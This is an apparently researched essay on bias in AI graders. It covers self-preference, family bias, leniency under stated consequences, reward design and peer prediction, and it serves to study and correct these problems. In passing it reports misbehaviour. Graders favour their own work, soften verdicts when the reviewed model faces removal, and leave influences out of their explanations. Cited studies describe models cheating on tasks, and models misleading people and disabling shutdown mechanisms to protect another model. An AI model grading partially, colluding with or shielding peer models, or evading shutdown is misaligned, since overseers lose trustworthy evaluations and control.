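A grader may not be playing favourites even when it chooses its own wrong answer. It may be repeating the mistake it made when solving the problem, and would then accept the same wrong answer from anyone. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to graders' difficulty in judging hard questions.

Open-ended questions have no checkable result, so researchers have to adjust for quality in another way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked only at pairs of answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions each. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often each grader chose its own answer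 from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models. This removes the effects of answer order and of a general preference for some style.

More capable graders were not reliably less biased. Several of the most capable could tell good answers from bad ones and still strongly preferred their own. The adjustment is imperfect, though. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so some of the pairs classified as equal probably weren't. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal about 80% of the time, on cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

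Chae and colleagues had models choose story ingredients instead of writing prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients from the same list of 200, and did this 30 times. Each ingredient was one sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. The models then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which model had made each one. Every selection used the list's wording, so none carried a model's own writing style. But the models had characteristic tastes, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

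Seven of the ten graders scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. After the researchers accounted for how severe each grader was and how well each model chose, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two graders that gave nearly everything similar scores.

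Individual graders can still show favouritism when the average is near zero, which matters to a developer that relies on only one. When the researchers allowed self-preference to differ from grader to grader, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on which quality the graders were scoring. The experiment also removed the style that a grader might favour in ordinary answers, so it shows that these graders had no general preference for their own choice of content, but they could still prefer their own prose.

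### Models from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and design, so a grader might favour answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The graders, one from each family, never judged their own answers. They compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements.

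A grader may choose its own family's answers more often than those of other families because they are better, so the size of this preference is a poor measure of bias. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. Qwen looked heavily biased by this measure and Yi looked impartial, but Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the grader. If Yi's answers do better with a Yi grader than with the other three graders, the quality of the answers can't be the reason, because all four graders judged the same text. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

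| Family that wrote the answers | Wins with its own family's grader | Wins with the other graders | Difference in points | Gap by the obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (from unrounded figures) | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

All four families did better with their own grader, by 6.7 points on average. Two people also judged 400 of the comparisons without knowing which family had written which answer, and they agreed on 266. Taking their verdicts into account did not reduce the graders' estimated preference for their own family.

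These graders also chose a different winner in 55% of comparisons when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which cancels the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those comparisons. The estimate may therefore be too low, and it may not apply to more consistent graders.

A difference of 6.7 points is about 0.27 in log-odds. Under the formula for the best attainable model, with a drift penalty λ of 0.1, a preference of that size would raise the favoured kind of answer from 50% to 94% of the model's answers.

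Family preference isn't always this large. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) found only minor family preferences when larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models ranked feedback on stories, some of it from smaller models in the same families, although Awuni and colleagues also tested all three families. Many of the smaller models had been further trained on feedback, which may have made their writing less typical of their family.

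### Models that learned from the grader

Developers often train new models on text that another model wrote, so a model can pick up a grader's habits without belonging to the same model family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether graders favour such models. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then graded comparisons between the resulting student models on two standard sets of questions.

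The study's score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the grader. For each student, it is the difference between the win rate under its own teacher and its average win rate under both teachers, divided by that average. If two students each won half their comparisons on average, a score of 28% would mean that each won about 64% when its own teacher graded and 36% when the other teacher did.

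| Teachers | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The preference was large whenever Gemini was one of the two teachers, and absent when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. The score only compares two graders, so GPT-4o and Llama may both have been impartial towards these students, or they may have shared the same bias.

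Differences in quality between the students can't explain a high score on their own, because both teachers graded the same students. A difference in the graders' accuracy could explain part of it. Suppose GPT-4o's student deserves to win 70% of the time against Gemini's. GPT-4o grades accurately and gives it 70% of the wins, while Gemini is less accurate and gives it 60%. Gemini's student then wins 40% of the time when Gemini grades and 30% when GPT-4o does. The score comes to 11%, although neither grader favours its own student. Reaching 28% would take a much bigger gap in accuracy.

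The bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in a student's training data, as we would expect if that text caused it. It also tended to be greatest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn superficial habits such as formatting, which the teacher then rewards. The bias was strongest on subjective questions. The graders had difficulty recognising their own students' work.

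A developer can easily create the same situation in training, as happened when GPT-4o had two roles in training Tülu 3. The trained model then starts out with some of the grader's habits, and the grader may reward it for keeping them.

### Answers labelled as the grader's own

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a grader in the prompt whose work it is judging. For each of the ten graders, they picked 40 pairs of story selections that the grader had scored almost equally when they were unlabelled. One selection in each pair was the grader's own. They then showed the grader each selection once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half the labels were false.

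Graders scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when they were labelled as the grader's own than when they were labelled as another's. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten graders favoured selections labelled as their own, but they differed in how their scores moved from those they gave without labels. Six raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered its "own" by less.

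The label "another language model" also identifies the selector as a machine, which "your own selection" doesn't, so some of the gap could be a penalty for machine authorship. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found such a penalty in six older graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. These graders tended to prefer an answer labelled as human to one labelled as a language model's, though they preferred either to an answer of unknown origin. A label such as "another person's selection" would help to separate this penalty from the effect of ownership.

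Chae and colleagues found the effect again, though weaker, when they used research proposals that the models had written. A separate model had first rewritten all the proposals in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so a label doesn't make a grader more generous on every criterion.

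Authorship labels matter only if the grader sees them, and a developer can usually leave them out. Hiding authorship is harder when a model criticises and revises its own drafts, because the prompt or the conversation may show who wrote them.

### Leniency when a low score has consequences

A grader can also be too generous without favouring any particular model. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 graders judge recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones, and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The graders tended to pass failed attempts, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. On 284 hard cases, the best grader was right less than 70% of the time. The graders relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots, which would explain the leniency without any favouritism towards the agent.

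In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked whether graders become more lenient when they are told in the prompt what will happen to the model under review, as managers do when their ratings affect pay. They used 1,520 answers fixed in advance. Some were clearly safe, some were refusals and some were openly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as an answer that describes dangerous chemical reactions as general knowledge without safety warnings.

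Three graders marked every answer as safe or unsafe under four different prompts, for 18,240 judgements in all. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Two warned that models with low scores would face retraining or permanent removal, and one promised that models with high scores would reach millions of users. The graders missed more of the borderline answers whenever the prompt mentioned consequences, as the results from HarmBench, one of the study's two safety benchmarks, show:

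| Grader | Marked unsafe with no consequences | Retraining | Removal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

If a developer used such verdicts in training and deducted one point for each answer marked unsafe, the average penalty for a borderline answer would fall from 0.33 to 0.23 points in the largest case, DeepSeek-R1 under the promise of deployment. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues attribute this drop to the threat of removal, but their own results show a detection rate of 30.8% under that threat. The drop amounts to about 15 answers out of 150 and is the most extreme of 72 results on the two safety benchmarks. The average shift across all types of answer was about 3 percentage points.

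The paper's statistical case for a general effect is weaker than it looks, because it counts some unchanged results as lenient. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 results as lenient, and calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the paper's full figures, the grader became more lenient in 46 results, didn't change in 10 and became stricter in 16.

The calculation also treats the 72 results as independent, although the graders judged the same answers and each set of three results shares one baseline. If a grader happened to be unusually strict in the baseline run, all three prompts with consequences would look lenient. Averaging over the three prompts leaves 24 results, of which 17 are more lenient, 5 are stricter and 2 show no change. If the 24 were independent, a split at least that lopsided towards leniency would happen by chance less than 1%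 of the time, but they aren't fully independent either.

Most of the lenient results came from HarmBench, where 30 of 36 were lenient. On WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, 16 were lenient, 13 were stricter and 7 didn't change. The tally leaves out a third set of answers, which were to general questions. On that set, DeepSeek-V3 was more lenient towards flawed answers but harsher on refusals.

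A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control prompt with a neutral notice. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other prompts added a notice, headed "important context" in capitals, about a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision. Any added notice might have changed the verdicts, even one on an unrelated subject. The deployment prompt strengthens this doubt. Gupta and colleagues expected it to make graders stricter, because a harmful model would reach more people, but it made them about as lenient as the threats did.

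The three graders were also older open models, and they are more closely related than they seem, because the version of DeepSeek-R1 used is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Their results don't show how current commercial graders would behave.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for any mention of consequences and report finding none in 4,560 judgements. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which one would expect to appear occasionally in discussions of dangerous chemicals. If only one judgement in a thousand contained such a word by coincidence, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The search may therefore have been faulty.

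Other evidence does suggest that graders' explanations leave out things that influenced them. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, graders almost never mentioned the label giving an answer's source. Date labels had a stronger effect than source labels. When the researchers swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" between two factual answers, how often GPT-4o chose the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, and it never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader's explanation includes everything that affected the score, or that a grader has resisted an influence it mentions.

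### Behaviour and motive

The experiments measure graders' verdicts, and the reasons for those verdicts remain largely conjecture. The best-supported explanation is for family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each grader. On average, a grader gave each successive word, or part of a word, about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. A grader may therefore score an answer higher because it resembles what the grader would have written, without identifying the author. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

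Predictability can't explain the effect of labels, because Chae and colleagues changed the label but not the selection. They suggest that a grader treats work differently when a label or a familiar style marks it as the grader's own, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. Graders could also have learned from human writing that people speak well of their own work.

Yang and colleagues call capable graders with a strong self-preference "Machiavellian", and Gupta and colleagues call the leniency they found "evaluation faking". Both terms imply intent, but neither experiment tested whether a grader was pursuing a goal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has made models inclined to avoid conflict whenever a judgement seems important, which wouldn't require any concern for the model under review. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) provides more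 direct evidence of models acting on another model's behalf. In that study, models gave misleading information and disabled shutdown mechanisms to protect another model, and inflating scores could serve the same aim.

A better experiment could narrow down the explanations for leniency. In all three of Gupta and colleagues' prompts that described consequences, a high score benefited the model under review or spared it a bad outcome. Researchers could add one prompt with an irrelevant notice and another in which models with high scores face removal. If graders became more lenient under both, the added text alone would be enough to explain the leniency. If they became stricter only when a high score led to removal, their verdicts would be in line with the reviewed model's interests, although the experiment wouldn't show why.

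## What can serve as an incentive for an AI grader?

An AI grader isn't paid and has no contract to lose, but a developer can still influence its verdicts. They can change the grader itself by rewarding certain verdicts during training, or test several existing graders and keep the best one. A developer can also put a statement about consequences or payment in the prompt, which changes only the text the grader reads before giving a verdict.

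### What a training reward does

Rewarding a grader is simplest when the developer knows the right answer. Suppose the developer has two solutions to a maths problem, one of them correct. The grader writes out its reasoning and picks the solution it thinks is correct, and a program gives this verdict a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the grader judges the same pair several times. If three of its four verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75. The right verdicts score 0.25 above the average, so the algorithm makes them and the reasoning behind them slightly more likely. The wrong verdict scores 0.75 below the average, so it becomes much less likely. If the four verdicts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the grader learns nothing from the pair.

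The algorithm does this by adjusting the grader's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The grader never receives the reward the way a rater receives a bonus, and it doesn't have to know about the reward or want it. Similarly, a farmer who saves seed only from the sweetest melons will get sweeter melons over the years. The grader's habits also remain after the rewards stop, whereas a rater may become careless when a bonus ends.

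A capable model might also learn to work out what earns a reward and deliberately pursue that reward. It could then judge carefully only when it expected to be checked. But the method doesn't require such a motive, and a grader's improvement in training isn't evidence that the grader has one.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Rewarding a grader for correct verdicts trains it to give verdicts that don't reflect its uncertainty. Suppose the grader's reasoning supports a 70% probability that answer A is better. Choosing A every time earns 0.7 on average, while choosing A 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training therefore teaches the grader to choose A every time. A reward model fitted to many such verdicts would learn that A is almost certainly better.

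The developer can instead ask for a probability and score that. Under a proper scoring rule, the grader gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that its evidence supports. Squared error is one such rule. If the true probability is 70% and the grader reports *p*, then

expected squared error = 0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

If a grader is 70% sure of its answer, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25, so understating confidence by 0.2 is penalized as much as overstating it by 0.2. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is also proper, meaning that honest reports earn the best expected score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A plausible rule that isn't proper is to reward the grader with the probability it gave to the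 right answer. Its average reward for reporting *p* would then be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so it would do best by claiming to be certain.

A proper scoring rule gives a grader an incentive to be honest only about the outcome used to compute its score. If that outcome is the raters' choices, the grader learns to predict those choices, including any bias in them.

A grader whose reward rises with the scores it gives has an incentive to inflate them. Suppose the trusted score for an answer is 6 out of 10. If the developer penalises the grader by the squared distance from that score, giving a 10 incurs a penalty of 16 points. If the grader's reward is instead whatever score it gives, a 10 earns the highest reward for every answer, and the scores soon carry no information. This could happen by accident when one model both writes and grades answers, and training adjusts both roles to raise the grades. A developer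 creates a similar pressure when it tries several graders and keeps the one that gives its new model the highest scores.

### Accuracy and bias can move separately

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained graders with and without examples meant to expose their biases. They started with pairs of answers from a preference dataset, which recorded the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers with some tempting feature. The paper illustrates one such feature with an answer that cites an authoritative-sounding book to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. For other biases, the researchers kept the same answers but changed the context, for example by stating that most people preferred the worse one. The grader earned 1 point for matching the recorded preference and lost half a point for a badly formatted verdict.

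The researchers tested the graders on 4,504 pairs covering twelve biases, including those towards long answers, confident answers and the answer shown first. Each grader judged every pair twice, once in its original form and once with a feature likely to tempt a biased grader into choosing the worse answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with the tempting feature | Right verdicts that the feature reversed |
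|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Reward, ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Reward, with bias-exposing pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed, while the share of reversed verdicts fell by more than half. On four general tests of graders, the grader trained with the bias-exposing pairs scored between 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points lower than the one trained on ordinary pairs, but still higher than the untrained one. The reward mattered more than imitation, since the feature still reversed 26.4% of correct verdicts when the researchers only trained the grader to copy GPT-4o's reasoning and verdicts.

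The bottom row also suggests that the training went too far. The feature doesn't change which answer is better, so an impartial grader should do about equally well with and without it, but this grader did 5 points better with it. It may have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer, because GPT-4o had added these features only to wrong answers. The added features might also have made the worse answers easier to spot, but none of the 18 existing graders in the study became more accurate when the feature was present. Zhou and colleagues could check by adding the same features to the better answers. If accuracy fell, the grader would have replaced one bias with the opposite bias, as some umpires may have done when cameras monitored them.

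Accuracy can mislead developers when they choose a grader as well as when they train one. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested judged 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs correctly. The tempting features reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts but only 11.4% of the second's, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have kept the more biased model.

### Does the grader already have the information?

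A training reward should work best when a grader already computes something useful but fails to use it. Similarly, a bonus helps a proofreader who can find more mistakes by trying harder, but not a transcriber who can't make out the words. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for such unused information in 50 graders, using comparisons in which the worse answer had been made to look better. The graders' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

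The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, on the numbers a grader computes while reaching its verdict. The probe matched the human labels 84.6% of the time. Much of that accuracy could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would have matched 79.9% of the labels. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still matched 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The graders therefore held some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

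On one widely used set of people's choices between chatbot answers, however, the probe did slightly worse than the graders' own verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. It also had no advantage when graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that finding a signal inside a grader doesn't show that the grader uses it.

### Peer prediction among models

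The training rewards described so far need a reference answer. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to models. The participants are the models under evaluation. Another model acts as a predictor, which the paper calls an expert although it can be small and weak. The procedure for each question is:

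1. Every participant writes an answer.
2. The predictor estimates how likely participant B was to write the exact answer it wrote. To learn B's habits, the predictor first sees B's answers to a few other questions.
3. The predictor makes the same estimate after also seeing participant A's answers, including A's answer to the current question.
4. A's score increases if its answer made B's easier to predict, and decreases if it made B's harder to predict.

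The score A earns from B is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

Suppose the predictor initially gives B's answer a probability of 20%. If A's honest working raises this to 40%, A earns ln 2, or about 0.69. If a misleading answer from A lowers it to 10%, A loses the same amount. Real answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so their probabilities were tiny, but A's score depends only on the ratio between them. The procedure repeats with every participant in each role. The predictor never has to judge which answer is better, and the scheme can score its predictions with the logarithmic rule, which rewards accurate probabilities.

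A developer can use the scores to rank models or to choose good and bad answers for training. The developer could apply the same method to graders, since a grader's written verdict is also an answer to a question.

Qiu and colleagues present two theorems. The first assumes that participants and predictors all start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof shows that a participant's expected score measures how much its answer reveals about the others' answers, and distorting an answer can't add information. But another equilibrium can score equally well, because if every participant consistently swapped true and false, their answers would reveal just as much about one another.

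The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population and don't differ without limit. With enough participants and predictors, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. The number of each that guarantees this is

(16*v* / ε) × ln(*v* / ε + *K* / δ)

where ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *K* is the number of possible answers. The remaining term, *v*, limits how much beliefs differ and how strongly participants' answers are related. With *v* at 2, ε at 0.1, δ at 5% and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. (The proof mentions a version with ε squared, which would require even more.) Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem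 doesn't guarantee it.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used far smaller groups, often four participants and one predictor, so only their results can show whether the method works at that size. In one, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the predictor was about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the scores of an ordinary AI grader about 50 times as large as the predictor.

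Another set of experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Ordinary AI graders did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can predict much of B's answer without A's, whereas a weak one depends more on A's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one harms it more. They found the same trend with the model described earlier that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

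Other results were less consistent. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination of predictor and participants. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with a predictor of 7 billion, so right answers tended to score lower with the larger predictor. An ordinary grader with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

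Peer prediction also worked better in some subjects than in others. When the researchers averaged results by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics, and 0.33 in other subjects. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in the subjects where developers can most easily check answers by other means.

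### When graders share a mistake

As with human raters, peer prediction can reward graders more for making the same mistake than for judging carefully. Suppose two careful graders agree on 70% of comparisons, while two that pick the longer answer agree on 95%. If the predictor starts from even odds and has learned how often each pair agrees, a careful grader receives an average reward of about 0.08 per comparison, and one that picks the longer answer receives about 0.49. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each participant has only one thing to report.

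The second theorem requires graders' beliefs to be independent draws. AI graders are unlikely to meet this condition because they often learn from overlapping text and from one another's outputs. Adding graders that learned from the same text may add little diversity. Even if the graders were independent, the incentive would only encourage them to report what they believe. If nearly all of them had learned the same false claim, they would score well by honestly repeating it.

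Qiu and colleagues tested part of this objection with honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, Mistral, Llama and Gemma. They used equal numbers of each version, so the scheme couldn't succeed merely by rewarding resemblance to an honest majority. Small predictors still did well. But the deceptive models were told to lie, which is different from all three families learning the same mistake from a shared source.

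In some set-ups, the result depended on how many participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four copies of Llama, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller predictor, honest participants usually still scored higher, although results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general protection against participants who collude.

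### Promises and threats in the prompt

Payment is the most obvious incentive to offer in a prompt, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't help. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their overall performance on difficult academic tests. Performance on some individual questions changed a lot, but the researchers couldn't predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. A developer who tried a tip on a few examples could easily mistake such a change for an overall improvement. The study tested how well models answered questions, and the effect on grading might be different.

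The nearest test of announcing an audit also concerned models doing tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological experiment on cheating by AI models, included a cue about a guardian, which in criminology means someone in a position to prevent an offence. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of episodes without the cue and 75% with it. The cue made no clear difference to a DeepSeek model (67% without, 63% with) or a Qwen model (68% without, 70% with). Threatening the three models with shutdown had no effect, while repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%. The researchers designed most of these analyses after seeing the main results and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the drop in GPT-5.6's cheating needs to be replicated.

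Threats aimed at the model under review did seem to make graders more lenient in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. If graders were weighing the consequences, the harsher threat should have had the larger effect, as the researchers predicted. Their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks show the opposite. Graders marked an average of 2.2 percentage points fewer answers as unsafe when low scores would lead to retraining, but only 1.3 points fewer when they would lead to permanent removal. (The paper's own summary gives 3.0 and 2.6, which don't match its detailed results.)

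A prompt can also bias a model by mentioning someone else's pay. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight models gave business advice in 5,757 trials. When they reported to a chief executive whose bonus depended on short-term earnings, they recommended cutting long-term investment to raise those earnings. An irrelevant measure, included as a placebo, had no such effect, so the bias probably didn't come from the extra text alone. Explicitly telling the models to disregard the bonus countered the bias better than a general disclosure or a reminder about other people's interests. These models were advisers, but a developer could give a grader the same instruction or leave such information out of the prompt.

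Instructions on how to judge may be more useful than promises. Yang and colleagues had graders compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% without retraining.

No published experiment seems to have offered an AI grader compensation for honest verdicts and then delivered it. Such an offer could work as an incentive only if the grader had a stable preference that the developer could satisfy and treated the promise as credible. The developer would also need a way to tell honest verdicts from dishonest ones, or the grader could receive the compensation for either.

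### Who grades the grader?

A developer needs a standard for deciding which verdicts to reward, and that standard often comes from another grader. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote the bias-exposing answers and then checked that they were worse, discarding 11.9% of them. To test whether GPT-4o was too lenient with its own answers, the researchers had a Qwen model repeat the check, and the two models agreed on 83.7% of cases. This agreement supports GPT-4o's check less than it seems to, because if Qwen discarded a similar share, the two models would have agreed on about 79% of cases even by discarding answers at random.

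A second AI grader can check the first, but then the second needs checking too. Yang and colleagues used two AI graders to decide which answers were equally good, and then needed three human experts to test those decisions. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probe on human labels. Peer prediction produces scores without labels, but Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on tasks with known answers.

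A chain of AI graders has to end in something that no AI grader decides. For a computer program, this can be a test that the program passes or fails, and for a forecast, it can be what actually happens. For a condolence message, it is a person's opinion. A grader trained to recognise correct mathematics may also be good at judging condolence messages, but a developer can't find out without asking people.

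Checking a grader takes far fewer human judgements than replacing it would. If people judge 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons and agree with the grader on 80% of them, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure, whether the grader makes ten thousand similar judgements or ten million. At $30 an hour, 1,000 judgements that take an hour each would cost $30,000. A developer could therefore afford to give the people who check the grader much more time than it gives ordinary raters.

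## How can a rating scheme be set up against favouritism?

A developer can pay evaluators to be impartial only if it can measure how partial they are. For a single human rater, that can take more test comparisons than the rater will ever make. A rating scheme therefore has to rely mostly on controlling which answers evaluators judge and what they know about those answers. The developer can still use measurement to find where favouritism occurs and check whether the controls have worked.

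### Telling favouritism from good judgement

In a crossed design, every evaluator judges answers from every source. Suppose companies P and Q each use their own model both to write answers and to grade them, with these average scores out of ten:

| | P's answers | Q's answers |
|---|---|---|
| P's grader | 8 | 6 |
| Q's grader | 7 | 7 |

P's answers lead by 2 points with P's grader and tie with Q's answers under Q's grader. Better answers would raise both scores in a column, and a more generous grader would raise both scores in a row, so neither explains this difference. It suggests favouritism, but the four scores aren't enough to establish whose, even though only P's grader looks biased. If an impartial third grader puts P's answers ahead by 1 point, each company's grader favours its own company's answers by 1 point. If the third grader puts them ahead by 2, only Q's grader is biased.

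The scores for Qwen and Yi in Awuni and colleagues' experiment were misleading in the same way, because looking at one grader at a time adds a quality effect to the favouritism. The sum was 8.4 + 7.6 = 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and −8.0 + 7.6 = −0.4 for Yi.

A developer can apply the same design to people by comparing groups, such as raters with different political views who judge answers that lean toward each side. No rater has to judge every answer, as long as the developer assigns answers to raters at random.

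Developers can use matched pairs to test whether raters favour a particular feature, such as an opening compliment. A developer takes two answers of similar quality and adds a compliment to one of them, chosen at random. If the compliment makes no difference, the answer with it should win about half the time over many pairs.

The added feature must not change the quality of the answer. Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs for each of twelve biases and had a strong model remove any in which the change had altered which answer was better. They also counted a verdict as biased only if the grader had judged the original pair correctly, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't be counted as bias. If the strong model shares the bias, however, it may remove the wrong pairs.

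Mistakes can also inflate measurements of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), by Roytburg and colleagues and mentioned earlier, corrected for graders' difficulty with hard questions. On a set of maths problems, the measured self-preference of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 46.6% to 8.3%. For a small Llama model, it fell from 16.2% to −7.3%. A developer that relied on the uncorrected figures could have rejected a grader for a bias it didn't have.

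### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose an impartial evaluator would choose the answer with the suspect feature half the time. Let *d* be the size of the tilt away from an even split, so that *d* is 0.05 for a split of 55 to 45. The number of comparisons needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 1.96 / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so an impartial evaluator fails the test 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a tilt of the given size four times out of five. Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many comparisons.

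The table assumes that an AI grader takes five seconds per verdict and judges each pair in both orders. A rater judges 400 comparisons a week, of which 20 are hidden test pairs.

| Split to detect | Comparisons | One AI grader | One rater | 50 raters together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | about 50 | 8 minutes | 2.5 weeks | less than a day |
| 60/40 | about 195 | 33 minutes | 10 weeks | 1 working day |
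| 55/45 | about 780 | 2 hours | 39 weeks | 4 working days |
| 53/47 | about 2,180 | 6 hours | 2 years | 11 working days |

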